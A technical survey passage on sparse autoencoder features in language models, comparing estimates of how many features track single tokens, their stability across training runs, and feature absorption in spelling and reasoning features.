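A feature that fires on "arian" only after "Libert" is a tokenization artifact, as defined earlier, because it would not fire if the tokenizer had split the word into "Liber" and "tarian".

Such a feature may also be part of a real computation. Single-token features can arise without any learned processing, but a feature that separates "Libertarian" from "vegetarian" at the same final token must also draw on the earlier piece of the word. The experiment with capital cities shows that models rely on the results of this computation. These features are therefore useful for studying how a model processes text, but one would be a poor detector for libertarian politics because it would miss the word whenever the tokenizer split it differently.

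A feature for a whole word should fire on the word's last token, which may be "arian" under one split and "tarian" under another, or on its only token if the word isn't split. The feature represents the same word in each case, so it isn't an artifact of tokenization.

SAE features can make it hard to tell whether a model has combined a word's pieces or only holds them in the same vector. As the earlier calculation showed, the sparsity penalty favors one feature for a frequent combination over two separate features. An SAE could therefore learn a "Libert" + "arian" feature that looks like a word feature when attention has put information about both pieces in one vector but no MLP has combined them yet.

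Splitting the word in a different place can separate these cases only if the model reassembles the word from the new pieces, and "advance" + "d" shows that it may not. It therefore makes sense to check first whether the model has reassembled the word, for instance with Busigin and Pinter's probe.

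## How many features respond to a single token or short phrase?

Estimates of the share of SAE features that respond to a single token range from about 1 percent to more than 40 percent. The two main studies give different estimates even for the same dictionary, so differences between models can't fully explain the range. The estimates differ mostly because the studies define a single-token feature differently.

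### Common tokens in a GPT-2 dictionary

The high estimate comes from *Tokenized SAEs*, which examines RES-JB, a widely used public set of SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 small. Each layer's SAE has 24,576 features. The researchers estimate that 35 to 45 percent of the features mainly reconstruct common single tokens and that almost 70 percent reconstruct common pairs. These percentages add up to more than 100, so the two groups must overlap.

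The most detailed figures are for layer 8, where the researchers tried to predict which tokens would activate each feature. Seventy-six percent of the features responded to at least one token presented on its own. Among these, the prediction matched the most activating token for 39 percent and at least one activating token for 66 percent. Those shares equal about 30 and 50 percent of the whole dictionary, one below the headline estimate and one above it.

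They also examined the first 21 features of the layer 8 dictionary by hand. Nine responded to a single token, such as "in", "told", "example" or "Ste". Four responded to a collection of tokens, and three to a collection of token pairs, such as "sorry" and whatever comes after it. The other five involved attention to earlier text or were hard to classify.

Nine out of 21 is 43 percent, which agrees with the estimate, although the sample is tiny. The collections are harder to classify. One contains "weeks", "months" and "years", so the feature depends on particular tokens, but those tokens are related in meaning.

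Labels can make such features seem broader than they are. The feature that fires on "told" has two automatic labels on Neuronpedia. One mentions the word "told", but the other is "quotations", which would lead a reader to expect the feature to fire on "said" as well. Another of the nine fires on "Pier", and its labels include "words related to piers". Yet nearly all the tokens it makes most likely are word endings, such as "ments", "cers" and "achy". This suggests that the model often treats "Pier" as the start of a longer word. If so, the text the feature fires on often isn't about piers, despite the label.

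### Why short sequences take up so much of the dictionary

*Tokenized SAEs* attributes these features to an imbalance in the training data. Some short token sequences, or n-grams, are more than a million times as common in web text as an arbitrary sequence of the same length. The earlier calculation showed that the training loss favors frequent directions, so an SAE reduces its loss most by covering these sequences.

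This explanation works only if each vector depends mainly on the last few tokens. If it depended on the whole preceding text, the imbalance wouldn't matter much, because by the hundredth position the model has read a sequence that has probably never occurred before. To check how much the earlier text matters, the researchers gave GPT-2 small only the end of each text and compared the resulting vectors with the originals. The last three tokens were generally enough for a good approximation at every layer.

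Researchers compared the vector at the end of a prompt with the vectors for every token in the vocabulary, each given to the model alone. In more than 20 percent of prompts, the closest match was the prompt's own last token or a near-identical spelling of it. This held at every layer and in every model they tried, including a Gemma model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens.

The SAEs behave as this account predicts. In layers 5, 8 and 11, common tokens had lower reconstruction error than rare ones and activated fewer features. Both are signs that the dictionary has memorized the common tokens. The pattern was weaker for pairs of tokens. A minority of layer 8 features responded to none of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and the researchers thought these features were more semantically interesting.

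The number also depends on the size of the dictionary. A small dictionary has too few features to represent individual tokens, a medium one has features that each cover several tokens, and a large one has features specific to particular tokens. These more specific features can also activate in place of a general feature on inputs the general feature should cover, a failure known as feature absorption.

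### A lookup table for tokens

If SAEs spend features on tokens because tokens explain so much of each vector, supplying that part separately should free the features for other things. *Tokenized SAEs* does this by adding one learned vector per vocabulary entry to the decoder:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ + v(t)

Here t is the current token, v(t) is its entry in a lookup table, and the other symbols are the same as in an ordinary SAE. Each entry starts as a scaled copy of the vector the model computes when t is the only token in the text. The encoder doesn't use the table, so features still depend on the full vector x and could still respond to particular tokens. But a feature that did so would improve the reconstruction only slightly, because v(t) already provides most of what it would add.

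On GPT-2 small, tokenized SAEs (those with the table) reconstructed activations as accurately as ordinary SAEs with about 25 percent fewer active features. They also reached the ordinary SAEs' final quality 6 to 10 times faster. When the researchers fed in each vocabulary token by itself, fewer than 5 percent of the features in each tokenized SAE fired strongly on any single token.

That last figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the table's starting values come from isolated tokens, which leaves the features little to explain when a token appears alone. A feature could fail to fire on "told" in isolation and still fire on it in most sentences. A second test avoids this problem. It takes the passage that activated a feature most and finds how many of the passage's final tokens the feature needs in order to fire. With the lookup table, fewer features needed only one token and more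 needed at least three, so the shift towards context seems real but smaller.

The researchers also scored 20 features from each of five layer 8 dictionaries by hand, without knowing which dictionary each came from, on a complexity scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning). The lookup table raised the average score from 1.1 to 2.9 for a standard SAE and from 1.7 to 3.0 for a TopK SAE. However, RES-JB scored 2.5 without a lookup table, so much of the gain reflects baselines with unusually simple features. The researchers call these scores preliminary, which seems right given only 20 features per dictionary.

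GPT-2 small is also a very small model, with 124 million parameters. In Pythia-1.4B, which is about eleven times larger, the table again reduced the harm reconstruction did to the model's predictions, for instance from 0.076 to 0.045 at layer 12. Token vectors therefore still help in a larger model, but the experiment used SAEs trained on just 70 million tokens and measured only reconstruction, so it doesn't show that the features become more conceptual.

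### A stricter count in six models

The low estimate comes from a July 2026 study of 3.9 million public features in six models with up to 9 billion parameters. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, define a single-token feature as one that fires on one vocabulary item and its variants. They took the 20 top activating tokens for each feature and applied three tests:

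- The gap ratio, (v₁ − v₂) / v₁, must be at least 0.3, where v₁ and v₂ are the two highest activations.
- Purity must be at least 0.6. This is the share of the 20 places that the most frequent token fills, ignoring capital letters and leading spaces.
- The top token must begin with a word-boundary marker, which for GPT-2 is a space.

For example, a feature whose two highest activations are 10 and 6 has a gap ratio of 0.4. If "triangle" and "Triangle" together fill 15 of its 20 places, its purity is 0.75.

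In GPT-2 small, 364 features passed all three tests, and 331 of them (91 percent) were in layer 0. The study reports a prevalence of 1.48 percent for GPT-2 small, 0.47 percent for Gemma 2 2B and 0.14 percent for Gemma 2 9B, which suggests that single-token features become rarer as models grow.

These percentages divide a count from all layers by the number of features in one layer. GPT-2 small has 294,912 features across its twelve layers, so the 364 are actually 0.12 percent of the total. If the Gemma percentages were calculated the same way, they represent about 77 and 23 features, or 0.018 and 0.003 percent. The decline from the smallest model to the largest would then be 37-fold instead of about 10-fold.

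It isn't clear that prevalence declines across the three models. Cho and colleagues report a prevalence of 0.50 percent for Gemma 2 2B in layer 0 alone, which is more than their figure for all layers together. The two numbers can't come from the same count, and the layer 0 figure matches the output of a second detector that they use elsewhere. With only three models, which also differ in tokenizer and SAE training, the decline is suggestive at best. Cho and colleagues describe it as a qualitative trend.

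The concentration in layer 0 is more informative about the tests than about GPT-2. According to its configuration on Neuronpedia, the RES-JB dictionary for layer 0 reads the input to the first transformer block, which contains only the token and its position. Any feature that fires must therefore respond to one or more tokens, or to the position, yet only 1.35 percent of the layer's features pass the tests.

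The tests therefore pick out only a narrow subset of token-bound features. A feature that covers several different words fails on purity, and one that fires equally strongly on "Zero" and "zero" fails on the gap ratio, which counts different spellings separately. Even a token-bound feature can have a misleading label. The tokens that one layer 0 feature on Neuronpedia promotes most are four spellings of "Zero", but one of its labels is "references to the Raspberry Pi Zero", a small computer. The feature is computed before any attention, so it can't distinguish the computer from any other zero.

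Gemma 2 2B doesn't show the same concentration in layer 0, but its counts for individual layers come from the second detector, which doesn't use activations. It flags features whose direction points towards one token's embedding much more than towards any other. It accepts only the 1 percent of features in each layer with the largest gap, so it can never report more than about 1 percent. When Cho and colleagues applied it to eight SAEs with different designs at one layer of Gemma 2 2B, it flagged between 0.92 and 0.99 percent of features in six of them. They conclude that the activation function makes little difference to prevalence at that layer, but the cap would produce the same numbers even if the true shares were quite different.

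### What the whole-word rule leaves out

The third test, which requires a feature's top token to start with a space, cuts the GPT-2 count from 4,227 to 364. The headline figure therefore leaves out more than 90 percent of the features that pass on gap ratio and purity.

Cho and colleagues describe the rule as excluding subword fragments. Many of the 3,863 extra features probably do respond to fragments, such as the "arian" in "Libertarian", but Cho and colleagues don't list them, and the rule is a poor test for fragments. Most punctuation also lacks a leading space, as do complete words that open a line or follow a bracket. A fragment at the start of a word does have the space, so a feature for " Libert" would pass as a whole word.

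The top token appears verbatim in the label for 64 percent of the 364 features and 61 percent of the larger group. The extra features therefore look about as closely tied to one string as the others. This is only weak evidence, though, because a short token like "s" occurs in almost any label.

The excluded features matter most for tokenization, because a different tokenizer would split many of their strings differently. But 4,227 features are only 1.4 percent of the twelve dictionaries, and relaxing the thresholds to 0.2 and 0.5 raises the count only to 7,171, or 2.4 percent. The whole-word rule explains a large part of the low count, but far from all of the gap between it and the 35 to 45 percent estimate.

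### Does the model use single-token features?

A single-token feature could be accurate and still play no part in the model's predictions, so Cho and colleagues tested the effect of deleting such features. Wherever a feature was active, they subtracted its contribution from the residual stream and measured the change in the logit (the model's output score) for the feature's own token. In 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of model and SAE, deleting single-token features lowered the logit significantly more than deleting other features of similar strength.

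The effects are real but often tiny. In Gemma 2 2B with Google's Gemma Scope SAEs, the median change was −0.0024, which would lower the token's odds by about 0.2 percent if nothing else changed. In Llama-3.1-8B, the median change was −0.37, which would lower the odds by about 31 percent under the same assumption.

Part of the effect may also be automatic. The features in this experiment came from the second detector, which selects directions that resemble a token's embedding, and Gemma models use the same embeddings to score tokens at the output. Removing such a direction would tend to lower the token's logit even if the model used it for nothing else. To check this, the researchers compared the features with others whose directions were as similar as possible to the embedding. Removing the single-token features still did significantly more damage in eight of nine cases. Close matches were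 scarce, though, and in layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, removing the comparison features did about 70 percent as much damage.

The effect of a deletion depends on the layer. In Gemma 2 2B, deletions in late layers reduced the token's own logit 13 to 30 times as much as deletions in early layers. Across the Gemma models, early deletions disrupted the layers that followed 4 to 16 times as much as late ones. This makes sense if early layers use token identity for further processing, such as putting split words back together, while late layers use it to choose the next token.

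The choice of SAE also matters. LlamaScope is a set of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B and a related DeepSeek model. Deleting one of its features left the token's rank in a readout at the same layer within twice its original value in 96 to 98 percent of cases, evidently because other features carried the same information. For the two Gemma 2 models with Gemma Scope, the figure was 62 to 71 percent.

Deleting the feature for a given token can have different effects in two SAEs trained on the same model. In layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, deleting the feature for "al", as in "et al.", changed the logit by −0.38 with Gemma Scope and by −2.72 with an SAE of another design. The activation function doesn't seem to explain the difference, since two comparisons of different functions gave opposite results. Cho and colleagues suspect other parts of the training recipe.

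Labels also differ between SAEs. Two SAEs each have a feature that responds to "operatorname", a typesetting command. One is labeled "mathematical operators and functions" and the other "the string operatorname". The first label sounds like a concept, but both features detect the same string.

Cho and colleagues report that single-token features are 46 times as prevalent in Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope as in Llama-3.1-8B with LlamaScope, but this ratio doesn't hold up well. (An earlier workshop version, *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, gives it for layer 0 only.) Dividing Gemma's 0.14 percent by 46 gives 0.003 percent for Llama, which is one feature in a LlamaScope layer of 32,768. The researchers also explain that a conversion step in LlamaScope altered the activation patterns on which the first detector relies. Across all layers, the second detector finds 3,759 single-token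 features in Gemma 2 9B (0.55 percent) and 2,872 in Llama-3.1-8B (0.27 percent), a twofold difference in prevalence, though this detector has a ceiling.

### Inserting tokens into unrelated text

A third way of counting starts from features that seem to represent something abstract. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, ranked features by how much more strongly they activated on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. They kept the top 100 in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Then they took a few of the tokens that most activated each feature and inserted them into text that contained no reasoning. This was enough to activate 45 to 90 percent of the selected features, depending on the combination.

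These figures describe features selected by comparing two kinds of text, which favors features for words that only one kind contains, such as "Wait", so they aren't estimates for a whole dictionary. The researchers also tried several ways of inserting tokens and classified each feature by its strongest response, which raises the count. The test shows that certain tokens are enough to activate a feature, but other wordings might activate it too. Still, the test is strong evidence against taking a label like "reasoning" at face value.

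Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect this result, separate from the imbalance in the training data. They suppose that an activation vector from reasoning text has two parts:

h = a v₁ + b g

The first part is a fixed cue, such as the direction for "wait", with strength a. The second represents everything that varies between one piece of reasoning and another. It has overall strength b, spread randomly over k − 1 other directions. Even if the dictionary contains exactly the right directions, a sparsity penalty λ suppresses any coefficient below λ/2. The expected squared size of what survives from the second part is at most

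b² √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

If b = 1, λ = 0.5 and there are 100 varying directions, then u = 2.5, and at most 1.4 percent of the second, varying part survives. A cue of strength 1 falls only to 0.75. The varying part was just as strong overall, but too little of it lay in any one direction for more to survive.

The theorem applies to any stable cue, whether or not it is a token. If a model represented reasoning with a single consistent direction, an SAE would keep that direction just as easily. The result favors consistent cues, and tokens are among the most consistent things in text.

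### How 40 percent and 1 percent can both be right

| Source | What counts | Where | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tokenized SAEs* | Mainly reconstructs a common token | GPT-2 small, with most detail on layer 8 | 35–45% |
| Cho and colleagues | Passes all three tests | GPT-2 small, all layers | 0.12% (1.48% of one layer's width) |
| Cho and colleagues | Passes on gap ratio and purity only | GPT-2 small, all layers | 1.4% (17.2% of one layer's width) |
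| Ma and colleagues | Fires when a few of its tokens are inserted | Top 100 candidate reasoning features in each setting | 45–90% |

Both main studies used the RES-JB dictionary at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, so their results can be compared directly. One study inspected the first 21 features by hand and assigned nine of them to single tokens. The other applied the three tests to all 24,576 features and accepted one. Since the model, layer and dictionary were the same, the difference must come from how the studies defined a single-token feature.

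The strict and looser definitions capture different features. A feature that fires on "told" at various strengths, and weakly on a few other verbs, mostly reconstructs one token. It can still fail the strict tests, which require a top activation far above the second or one word in 12 of the top 20 places. Those tests identify near-perfect detectors of one item, which suits an experiment that deletes the features and measures the effect on a single logit. The looser count is a better guide to how often a feature labeled as a concept might actually track a token.

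Even under a fixed definition, the results vary with layer and dictionary size. By the strict tests, layer 0 of GPT-2 small has 331 single-token features and no later layer has more than 17, so an average over all layers hides most of the variation. Prevalence rises with dictionary size in both studies. Cho and colleagues found that it rose from 0.8 to 1.48 percent in GPT-2 small as the dictionary grew from 4 to 32 times the width of the residual stream.

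How the choice of model affects the count is the least certain. GPT-2 small, which is old as well as small, is the only model with both a loose and a strict count. Roughly a third to a half of the features in its later layers seem to follow common tokens. Nobody has published a comparable loose count for a large recent model, and the strict counts can't be used as a substitute.

### Which features recur in another training run?

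Some token features depend on chance in the SAE's training as well as on the tokenizer. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the random starting point. They counted a feature as recurring in another SAE if the cosine similarity between its direction and that of some feature there was at least 0.7. About 52 percent of features were stable, meaning they recurred in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and about 10 percent were unstable, meaning they recurred in 5 percent or fewer.

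To see how many different tokens activated each feature, the researchers computed its token entropy:

H = −Σ π(t) log π(t)

Here π(t) is the share of the feature's activations that fall on token t. A feature that fires on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally often on eight tokens has an entropy of about 2.1. The stable and unstable features each formed a low-entropy group and a high-entropy group. Unstable features ranged from punctuation and formatting to short subword fragments, while stable ones ranged from single words and close synonyms to concepts that text can express in many ways.

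The automatic labels show the same contrast. The word "substring" occurred in 38.9 percent of labels for unstable features, such as one for "Tor" at the start of words, but in only 11.3 percent of labels for stable ones. The word "phrase" occurred in 4.1 percent of labels for unstable features and 32.0 percent for stable ones. GPT-5 could tell stable from unstable features with 88 percent accuracy using only the labels.

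These percentages come from 1,020 unstable and 6,547 stable features with reasonably accurate labels, so about 400 unstable features and about 740 stable ones have "substring" in the label. Fragments are over-represented among the unstable features, but most features with this kind of label recur in nearly every run.

The unstable features' individual directions change from run to run, but together they span much the same region of activation space, so they aren't random noise. One possible explanation is that rare fragments have to share features, as *Tokenized SAEs* suggests for uncommon tokens, and each run groups them differently. The model would then have real information about "Tor", even though the particular feature that responds to it depends on the run. More training doesn't eliminate the unstable features, whose share levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens.

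Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features matter less to the model on average. Removing them harmed reconstruction and prediction far less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable features. This suggests that recurrence across runs could help identify features worth interpreting, but Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found an exception among the features whose deletion most harmed the model's predictions. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 such features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

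The cause is a few extremely large values, called massive activations, which put most of the variation in a model's vectors along one direction. A TopK SAE can rebuild that direction from many different combinations of features, and different runs produce different combinations. These features make up only about 1 percent of a dictionary, so they hardly affect an average over unstable features even though they dominate the top of the ranking. When Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training, 73 to 99.5 percent of the top 50 features recurred in the affected models. Across the whole dictionary, the share that recurred was still between 44 and 68 percent.

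## Why do features with general labels depend on particular words?

A feature labeled "starts with S" may fire on almost every word that begins with that letter, but never on "short". A feature labeled "reasoning" may fire mainly on "wait" and "let's". This can happen even when the model represents the general property clearly, because the sparsity penalty pushes an SAE to activate few features, and this affects which inputs each feature covers. In the spelling example, a feature for "short" fires in place of the general feature, which researchers call feature absorption. In the reasoning example, the SAE captures the recurring words but loses most of what varies around them.

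### How a narrow feature absorbs a general one

Suppose a model represents "starts with S" by a direction s and the word "short" by a direction w, both of length 1 and at right angles. At "short", the activation vector is s + w. If the SAE has one feature for each direction, both fire with activity 1 and the reconstruction is exact:

x̂ = 1 · s + 1 · w

A single feature can do the job just as well. The direction of the "short" feature changes from w to w + s, and the letter feature stays silent on this word:

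x̂ = 0 · s + 1 · (w + s)

The error is zero in both cases. If the penalty is λ times the sum of the activities, it is 2λ for the first solution and λ for the second. The letter feature still fires on other words with S, so a labeller who reads its strongest examples cannot tell that it doesn't fire on this one.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, gave the effect its name and proved that the loss falls steadily between the first solution and the second. They use a number δ that runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The letter feature's encoder reads along s − δw, and the "short" feature's decoder adds w + δs. At "short", the two activities are then 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction stays exact:

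(1 − δ)s + (w + δs) = s + w

If "short" fills a share q of all positions and other words with S fill a share r, the average penalty is

λ[(2 − δ)q + r]

Full absorption lowers the penalty by λq without making reconstruction worse. For example, with q = 0.05 and r = 0.20, the penalty falls from 0.30λ to 0.25λ. The reduction is largest for frequent words, which are also the most likely to have their own features because common short sequences dominate the training text.

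The proof leaves out the length of each feature's direction. With a loss that includes it, such as the one used for Claude 3 Sonnet, the penalty for the absorbed solution would be about 1.41λ instead of λ. Absorption would still reduce the penalty, but by less.

The proof also compares solutions along a single path, so it can't show that training ends in full absorption. Chanin and colleagues tested this by training an SAE with four features on artificial vectors built from four directions. The SAE recovered all four directions when they occurred independently, but it learned the absorbed solution when one occurred only with another, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S".

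Absorption was only partial when the data were less tidy. When the strength of the general direction varied, its feature still fired alongside the specific one, but with an activity of about 0.2 instead of 1. When the specific direction sometimes occurred without the general one, the general feature's activity was 0.67. Absorption also occurred in BatchTopK, a design that limits the average number of active features and has no penalty on their strength. Absorption helps there because turning off one feature allows another to be active within the limit.

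Similar arithmetic can favor the general feature. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider a family such as fruit, in which each member has a direction v + αrᵢ. The part v is common to the family, and rᵢ is specific to the member. Suppose k members are active at once and each active feature costs a fixed λ. Coding the members separately costs λk and leaves no error. Using only v costs λ and leaves an error of α²k. The shared direction is therefore cheaper when

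λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two active members and approaches 0.25 as more become active. For a single active member it is infinite, so the shared direction is never the better choice. Spelling falls under the single-member case because each token position has only one word. If the dictionary had room for every word, a letter feature would be unnecessary. By this reasoning, a "starts with S" feature exists mainly to cover words that have no feature of their own.

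Zhang and colleagues use "absorption" for the loss of the specific features, the reverse of what Chanin and colleagues mean by it. In 12 of 16 settings with artificial data, trained TopK SAEs switched close to the point predicted by Zhang and colleagues' formula. The evidence from a real model, Pythia-160m, is less direct. The researchers measured how far each noun family's shared direction stood out in the dictionary, which doesn't show which words a feature misses. They found the predicted ordering in families they had held back for the test (partial correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 at two layers), but they had developed this measure after their planned one turned out to depend mostly on family size.

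### First letters as a test

Spelling is a convenient test because every word has a known first letter. Chanin and colleagues showed Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters, then asked for the first letter of a new word. All the words were single tokens. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the model's activations at the word, then looked for the SAE feature that best matched the probe. Most of the SAEs came from Gemma Scope and had about 16,000 or 65,000 features.

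None of the SAEs' letter features did as well as the probes, so the information was present in the activations but no single feature captured all of it. In SAEs with few active features, the letter features seldom fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones. In SAEs with many active features, they missed fewer of the right words but fired more often on the wrong ones.

The "short" example comes from an SAE at layer 3. Its "starts with S" feature had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.81. That feature did not fire on "short", but a feature for variants of the word did. The "short" feature's direction aligned with the letter probe only about a fifth as well as the "starts with S" feature's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the letter direction.

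Deleting the "short" feature damaged the model's answer far more than deleting any other feature. When the researchers removed the letter direction from this feature and then repeated the deletion, the effect almost disappeared. The model had therefore been using the letter information in the "short" feature, so the resemblance the probe found was not a coincidence.

To measure how common this is, Chanin and colleagues counted a word as absorbed if it met three conditions:

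- The probe recognized the letter.
- All the main features for that letter were silent.
- One other feature, at least slightly aligned with the probe, had by far the largest effect on the answer.

The absorption rate is the number of such words divided by the number that the probe classified correctly. Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including some for small Llama and Qwen models, and was more frequent in wider and sparser SAEs. The count is conservative because it misses partial absorption and absorption shared among several features. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has moved information about the letter to the position where the model answers.

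*SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for comparing SAEs, replaced the deletions with a measure of how much each feature contributes along the probe's direction. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues used this benchmark in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) and found an absorption rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 features, about 40 of them active at a time. This rate isn't directly comparable with the 2024 rates because the benchmark also counts cases where the main features only partly capture the letter.

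Bussmann and colleagues also found an example unrelated to spelling. In a small model trained on children's stories, an SAE with 300 features had one that fired on "she", "her", "girl" and girls' names. The corresponding feature in an SAE with 1,000 features no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature. Someone using the larger SAE might conclude that the model doesn't treat Lily as a girl.

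### What later designs have changed

Bussmann and colleagues proposed the Matryoshka SAE, named after nested Russian dolls, to prevent absorption. It trains several dictionaries at once, each containing all the smaller ones, and adds up their errors:

L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features only. In their main experiment, m ranged from 2,048 to 65,536. If the letter feature is among the first 2,048 and the "short" feature comes later, the smallest dictionary has to reconstruct "short" without the "short" feature, so silencing the letter feature would increase the error. If both features were among the first 2,048, silencing the letter feature presumably wouldn't have this effect.

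In the same comparison, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, a tenth of BatchTopK's. It needed one feature per letter on average, compared with three for BatchTopK. But it explained slightly less of the variance in the activations (70 percent instead of 72 percent) and took about 50 percent longer to train.

This advantage may not hold in other settings. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared designs on GPT-2 small with 24,576 dictionary directions, about 120 of them active at a time. BatchTopK had the lowest rate of full absorption among the conventional designs, including Matryoshka, but its rate was still 21.4 percent. The model, dictionary size and sparsity all differ from the earlier comparison, so it isn't clear what removed the advantage.

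Dalili and Mahdavi's own design switches on groups of six directions together and has no sparsity penalty inside a group. It reduced full absorption of first letters to 8.7 percent. They also tested ten families of concepts, including weekdays, countries and animals. Absorption in the animal family, for example, would mean that features for particular animals take over part of the role of an "animals" feature. Partial and full absorption together averaged 46 percent across the families for Matryoshka, 53 percent for TopK and 55 percent for BatchTopK, compared with 24 percent for the grouped design.

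Part of that last difference comes from the scoring, which evaluates each group as a whole but the other SAEs' features one at a time. A fairer test used up to six directions from every design to identify which member of a family was present, such as which weekday. Accuracy was 86 percent with the groups and 69 percent with the best conventional design. The groups reconstructed activations slightly less well, and automatic labels predicted their activity less accurately.

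Absorption therefore affects concepts as well as letters, although most of the evidence is still about letters. Even *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes another hierarchical design, measures absorption with the first-letter task.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for inputs that features miss without choosing a concept in advance. They showed a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, asked it to write ten similar ones, and checked how many of those activated the feature. Of the features they tested in an SAE with a million features, 1,347 had labels that predicted their activity very well. Of these, 82 activated on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth.

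The new passages seem to have been suitable. Human judges read 62 that had failed to activate a feature and rated 79 percent of them indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83 percent for real examples. Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million, and it also fell with size in Matryoshka SAEs.

Absorption could explain this decline, but the test doesn't identify causes. It also can't distinguish features that track a word from features that track a concept, because similar passages tend to repeat the same words. In one of the paper's examples, every passage written for a watermelon feature contains the word "watermelon". A feature tied to that word could get a perfect score without firing on a description of the fruit that omits the word.

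### Why the penalty keeps cues

Absorption requires a hierarchy in which the specific thing implies the general one, but Ma and colleagues describe an effect that doesn't require one. Their theorem models reasoning text as h = av₁ + bg, where av₁ is a fixed cue such as "wait" and bg is the part that varies. It sets a low limit on how much of bg survives next to the cue.

If the dictionary's directions are at right angles, the best code can be worked out for each one separately. A coordinate of size x becomes

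z = sign(x) · max(|x| − λ/2, 0)

Anything smaller than λ/2 therefore disappears. The varying part has overall strength b, but each of its k − 1 coordinates has a typical size of only σ = b/√(k − 1). Spreading the same strength over more directions makes every coordinate smaller, while the threshold stays where it is. The expected squared size of what survives is

2b²[(1 + u²)(1 − Φ(u)) − uφ(u)], where u = λ/(2σ)

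Here φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. The theorem's bound is a simpler and somewhat larger version of this expression.

In the earlier example with 100 varying directions, each coordinate is typically about 0.1 and the threshold is 0.25, so on average only about one of the 100 coordinates exceeds it. The exact expression gives a survival of 0.24 percent, well below the bound of 1.4 percent.

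The version for TopK SAEs is much weaker. It limits the share of the varying part that survives to

K/(k − 1) · [2 ln(2(k − 1)) + 2]

With 50 active features, this bound is above 1 until there are about 850 varying directions, so it rules nothing out below that number. At 2,000 directions, it still allows 46 percent to survive.

Both versions assume a perfect dictionary, which contains exactly the right directions, and an idealized decoder, which finds the best code for every vector. A real SAE has to learn its directions, and it computes each code in one pass through an encoder.

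A real SAE can also add directions between the existing ones. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that this lowers the loss when a property occupies several dimensions and the penalty applies to the sum of the activities. The penalty makes every coordinate slightly too small, and one diagonal feature can correct several of these errors at once, reducing the total error by more than it adds to the penalty. The varying part may therefore be divided among many narrow features instead of disappearing. In an existing SAE for Mistral-7B, for instance, Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 features based on their responses to the names of the 12 months.

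The least realistic assumption is probably that the variation has no structure. Reasoning includes recurring steps, such as checking a result or dividing a problem into cases, and a model could have a stable direction for each. The penalty would not remove these directions. The theorem therefore gives a reason to doubt that one feature covers all reasoning, but not that there are features for particular kinds of reasoning.

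### Testing candidate reasoning features

Ma and colleagues count a feature as a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria:

- **Specificity:** it fires reliably on text that involves reasoning and much less on other text.
- **No spurious triggers:** it doesn't fire on other text just because that text contains phrases such as "therefore".
- **Invariance:** it keeps firing when the same reasoning is in different words or a different style.

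They looked for candidate features by comparing two collections of step-by-step reasoning with general web text, all split into 64-token passages. For each feature, they took its highest activity in each passage. They computed the effect size d by subtracting the average for web text from the average for reasoning and dividing by the standard deviation. In most configurations, they used d to choose the 100 candidates.

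Even at this stage, the candidates weren't especially good detectors of reasoning. In one configuration, the researchers chose features by how often they fired more strongly on a random reasoning passage than on a random web passage, and the selected features did so only about two-thirds of the time on average. The two reasoning collections also produced largely different candidates. In the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features were the same for both, fewer than one would expect if the method had found features for reasoning in general.

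In the injection test, the researchers usually inserted three tokens into a 64-token web passage, and they tried eight ways of inserting them. In the 14 main configurations, this activated 45 to 90 percent of candidates. Including the other eight configurations, which add three models and two ways of choosing candidates, widens the range to 43 to 96 percent.

These figures include small effects, because they count any d of at least 0.2. Only 23 to 66 percent of the candidates in the main configurations showed a large effect (d of at least 0.8), and in the two Gemma 2 models the share was 8 percent or less. Dependence on a few tokens therefore varies a lot between models and their SAEs, and the study doesn't explain why.

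In one configuration that the researchers examined more closely, placing the tokens at the start of the passage worked best for about 70 percent of the candidates. Tokens there have almost no context before them, so these features evidently need little preceding context. Injecting the tokens raised the candidates' average activity nearly to its level on real reasoning text (550 compared with 558), but raised their median activity to only about half its level on that text (69 compared with 144). A few very active features probably account for most of the similarity between the averages.

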